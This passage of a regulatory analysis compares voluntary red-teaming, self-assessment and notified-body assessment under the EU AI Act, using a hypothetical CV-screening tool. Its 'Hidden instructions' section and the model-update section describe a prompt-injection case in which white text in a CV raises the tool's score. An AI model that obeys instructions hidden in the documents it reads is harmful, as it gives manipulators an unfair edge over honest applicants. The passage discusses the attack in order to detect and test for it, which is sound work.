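| Object examined | The system's defences, within an agreed scope | Quality management system, technical documentation, development process and monitoring | Quality management system and technical documentation, with tests if needed |
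| Criteria and who sets them | Security criteria that the client and assessor agree | The AI Act's requirements, as the provider interprets them | The AI Act's requirements, as the notified body interprets them |
| Timing | Whenever the client asks | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Before sale, then periodic audits |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Everything the provider has | Documents, data sets and premises; the model itself as a last resort |
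| Independence | An outsider, usually chosen and paid by the company | None | A designated outsider, usually chosen and paid by the provider |
| Power to stop a sale | None, but a customer may refuse to buy | The provider must not sell a system that fails, but it judges the result | Can refuse the certificate the provider needs |
| What is published | Whatever the contract allows | The declaration of conformity and the instructions | The same, plus the certificate |
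| Response to updates | No new test unless someone orders one | The provider decides whether to reassess | The notified body decides whether to reassess |
| Cost and delay | €40,000 and three weeks (invented) | €3,000 to €7,500 for verification (the Commission's 2021 estimate) | No AI fees known; 6 to 18 months for medical devices in Spain |
| Legal effect | None by itself | The provider can declare conformity and apply the CE mark | The same, once the provider has the certificate |

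### The less obvious differences

A notified body has legal rights that a hired tester lacks, such as the right to enter the premises where the company develops its software. But it can examine the model itself only after other methods have failed, while a hired tester may get the model on the first day if the contract allows it. With the CV tool, neither could get the weights from the company, which rents its language model and doesn't have them. Both would depend on what access the supplier has agreed to provide.

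The voluntary assessor cannot forbid a sale, but the retailer could decline to renew its contract after a bad report. Under internal control, the company itself has to decide that its system fails, perhaps a week before launch. A notified body's refusal is harder to ignore. According to AESIA, the company can appeal, but it may reapply only after changing the system or the documentation. A company whose only problem was its documentation could therefore pass the second time with the same software.

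Compulsory self-assessment makes more information public than many voluntary assessments do. The tool's entry in the EU database must include the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, which state the tool's accuracy, while the company can keep a voluntary report secret. But neither compulsory procedure makes the test reports public, and AESIA tells companies that authorities must keep their technical documentation confidential. The retailer may therefore learn more from a security report it requires in its contract than from anything the company must publish by law.

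The voluntary test is also the more expensive of the two procedures open to the company. At the invented price of €40,000, it costs five to thirteen times the Commission's estimate for verification. Internal control is cheaper partly because it doesn't require anyone to attack the system.

Delay is the main burden of the third procedure. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain have usually taken 6 to 12 months, and more recently up to 18. If recruitment software took as long, a company planning to launch in March 2028 would have to apply between September 2026 and September 2027. The assessment might be quicker because the software needs no clinical evidence, or slower if the assessors are new to the subject.

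### Hidden instructions in an application

Suppose an applicant can raise a CV's score by at least ten points in 12 of 40 attempts by adding white text to it. These figures are invented.

The outside security assessment is the most likely to catch this fault, because the contract names the attack and defines success. A competent red team would try many wordings, and an attack that works this often should show up early. The team could still miss it if the scope excluded the rented model or the testers only reused old attacks.

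Under internal control, the result depends on what the company's engineers know. An engineer unfamiliar with prompt injection could complete every step of Annex VI in good faith and miss the fault, even though someone who knows the technique could find it in an afternoon. The engineers can't easily dismiss the attack as outside the law, since the European Union's recitals list "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. AESIA also advises providers to run the trials and tests that a requirement calls for and document the results.

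A notified body would probably notice if the technical file contained no tests with manipulated applications, and it could then order some. A plausible but weak test report is more dangerous. Suppose the file describes 40 manipulated CVs that had no effect, but all 40 contained the same outdated sentence. An assessor who accepts the report will miss the fault, while a red team that writes its own attacks has a good chance of finding it.

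### A missing risk-management record

The AI Act requires providers to document how they identify and reduce risks. Suppose the CV company discussed the risks at a few meetings but never wrote anything down.

The security tester would probably not report this gap, because the contract's criteria concern attacks and the tester writes a separate threat model instead of relying on the company's records. The threat model could even disguise the gap, since the company would then have a professional-looking document about risk. But that document would cover attackers, not the risk that the tool might give low scores to people who took time off to raise children.

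Internal control should catch a missing document. AESIA tells providers to collect all their technical documentation and check that it covers each of the Act's requirements. Even a small company without a security specialist can see that a document is missing. It is much less likely to notice that an existing document omits a risk, because the people checking it are often the ones who overlooked the risk.

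A notified body would be the most reliable at finding this fault, and could do so before the assessment had properly begun. Spain's notified body for medical devices asks for a separate folder for each part of the required documentation, so a gap is obvious. AESIA says that notified bodies often turn down an application at the start and wait for the company to correct visible deficiencies.

The company might respond by writing the whole record in a week. A later audit offers some protection against this, since an auditor can ask whether the record changed after a customer complained or a new attack appeared. If nobody has opened the record since the application, that suggests the company wrote it only for the assessor.

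### A model update after six months

Six months after launch, the supplier replaces the language model. The new model is better at summarising CVs, but it follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored.

The earlier security report covers only the old model. Unless the retailer's contract requires another test, nobody has to order one, and the company may keep showing customers that report.

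Under the two compulsory procedures, the question is whether the update is a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses an almost identical case, in which the seller of a recruitment tool switches to a newer general-purpose model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. It concludes that whether the switch is a substantial modification depends on what the original assessment anticipated.

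Under internal control, the company answers that question itself, and if it answers no, it avoids the work of a new assessment. A notified body would make that decision for the company, even about a change the company discovered only afterwards. The notified body is therefore the most likely of the three to catch the fault, provided it asks for new attack tests.

No procedure helps if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The company needs a contract that requires notice of model changes, and it could also run the same 50 test CVs through the tool every day to see whether the scores shift. Some of those CVs should contain hidden instructions.

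Schnurr points out that the exception for planned changes gives providers a strategic choice, since a company that describes many possible changes in its first assessment may avoid repeating it later. If the CV company writes in its file that the tool will always use the supplier's newest model, every update is arguably planned, even though nobody knows how the next model will behave. Schnurr argues that systems that keep learning after sale must stay within the limits set in their original risk assessment. It would make sense to treat planned model updates the same way, for example by listing the attack tests that each new model must pass before the company uses it.

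Smaller changes are harder to classify. A retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, change how much weight it gives to experience, or start using it for every job instead of only entry-level ones. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies that would benefit from clear and narrow rules. His examples are still useful because customers routinely make such changes.

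He suggests borrowing a test from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The test is whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Under that test, letting the CV tool open links in applications would probably count as a substantial change even if the model stayed the same.

A customer can also become legally responsible for a system without intending to. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer starts using its recruitment tool to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If these changes amount to a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and must carry out the conformity assessment itself.

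Faults in how systems interact may not trigger a reassessment. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to alert the ward staff. A planned update makes the first program more accurate, but the second was tested with the old ratings and may now give worse alerts. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A voluntary assessor could test the two together, but only if the hospital thought to request that test.

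### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

Autischer and colleagues tried a thorough self-assessment on a working emotion-recognition program. The program is part of RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to track the viewer's face and changes the film in response to the viewer's emotions. The original program was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it to repair the faults they found.

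The researchers assessed fairness and reliability, but the Fraunhofer catalogue also covers autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. Some of these also carried a medium risk, but the researchers didn't have time to examine them.

The first version of the program chose the right emotion out of four in about 54% of images, where guessing would give 25%. Testing then showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38. The maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the program rated the four emotions as almost equally likely even when it chose the right one. The accuracy figures in the documentation had obscured this.

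The researchers enlarged the program, added more images and labelled the faces by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy figures from before and after these changes come from different sets of images, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller. If 79% is the average over all the test images, the program's confidence is now too high for its accuracy, and an outside assessor might have counted that as a new fault.

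On fairness, the program was right for nearly 70% of white faces and 62% of African-American ones, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people aged 70 or over, it was right only 46% of the time. The researchers did not fix this because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the fault would have to be fixed before the program could be certified for other uses, but concluded that the program met the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability.

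The study is good evidence that self-assessment can find serious faults when the criteria are detailed and the assessors run real tests. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, because these researchers had no product to launch and wanted to find problems. Their decision about older people also shows how much discretion an assessor has when the criteria don't set a limit.

This assessment was not a legal conformity assessment. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not an official European standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The researchers also did not check a quality management system or carry out the procedure that leads to a declaration of conformity. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so without official standards or common specifications to follow, a commercial provider could not sell the program on the basis of even a perfect self-assessment once the rules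 apply. The CV company, by contrast, could do far less testing and still complete a legally valid procedure.

### Using outside evidence in a required procedure

The CV company can improve its internal control by commissioning the security test first and putting the report in its technical file. AESIA explains that only evidence based on the official standards or common specifications brings a presumption of conformity. With any other evidence, the company has to show how it meets each requirement. That is easier if the testers record the exact version they attacked and link each test to the part of Article 15 it concerns. In the hypothetical third procedure, a notified body satisfied with the report would not have to repeat the tests.

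Some outside evidence has a stronger legal status. Authorities and notified bodies must take into account reports from regulatory sandboxes, which let companies develop and test AI under official supervision. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, four months before the CV tool's duties begin. A certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers, once the scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't create that presumption.

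A provider of biometric software that qualifies for internal control can still choose a notified body and receive a real certificate, but the provider of the CV tool cannot. The European Commission's *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022) sets out the rules for other products. It is a note to national authorities about misleading certificates, many of them from the COVID-19 pandemic. Where the law doesn't require third-party assessment, a voluntary assessor may call its document a "certificate" only if it is a notified body for that specific area. No body can be notified for recruitment software such as the CV tool.

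A company notified for face recognition could still test the tool and write a report. According to a European Commission note, it would have to mark the work clearly as "non-notified" and leave its notified body number and the CE mark off the report. The note is older than the AI Act, but it interprets the general product rules on which the Act is based. The CV company would still have to complete internal control, because the outside report can't replace it.

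After a substantial modification, the company needs a new conformity assessment but may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. If the CV company replaces the language model, it should rerun the tests for hidden instructions, accuracy and bias. It can keep the results for the login page if that page and its connections are unchanged. If each partial retest costs €10,000 (another invented figure), a company that changes models four times a year would spend as much on retests each year as it did on the original assessment, so it has good reason to automate the routine ones.

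Reusing a voluntary test result in a conformity procedure fails when the test doesn't measure what the law requires. Under the CV company's contract, an attack is successful only if it raises a score by at least ten points. The report could therefore list no successful attacks even if one attack added nine points every time, which could move an applicant ahead of hundreds of others. The company would still have to show that this level of security is "appropriate" under Article 15.

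A voluntary test is not enough to support a declaration of conformity that covers more than the test did. If a red team used only English CVs for shop jobs, its report provides little evidence about how the tool handles all the jobs and all four languages the company sells it for.

Customers and courts may also have questions that legal approval doesn't settle. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability, and that passing a conformity assessment often doesn't establish that a system meets all the mandatory safety requirements. A retailer that wants to know whether anyone has tried to manipulate the CV tool should ask for the test report and check which model it covers.
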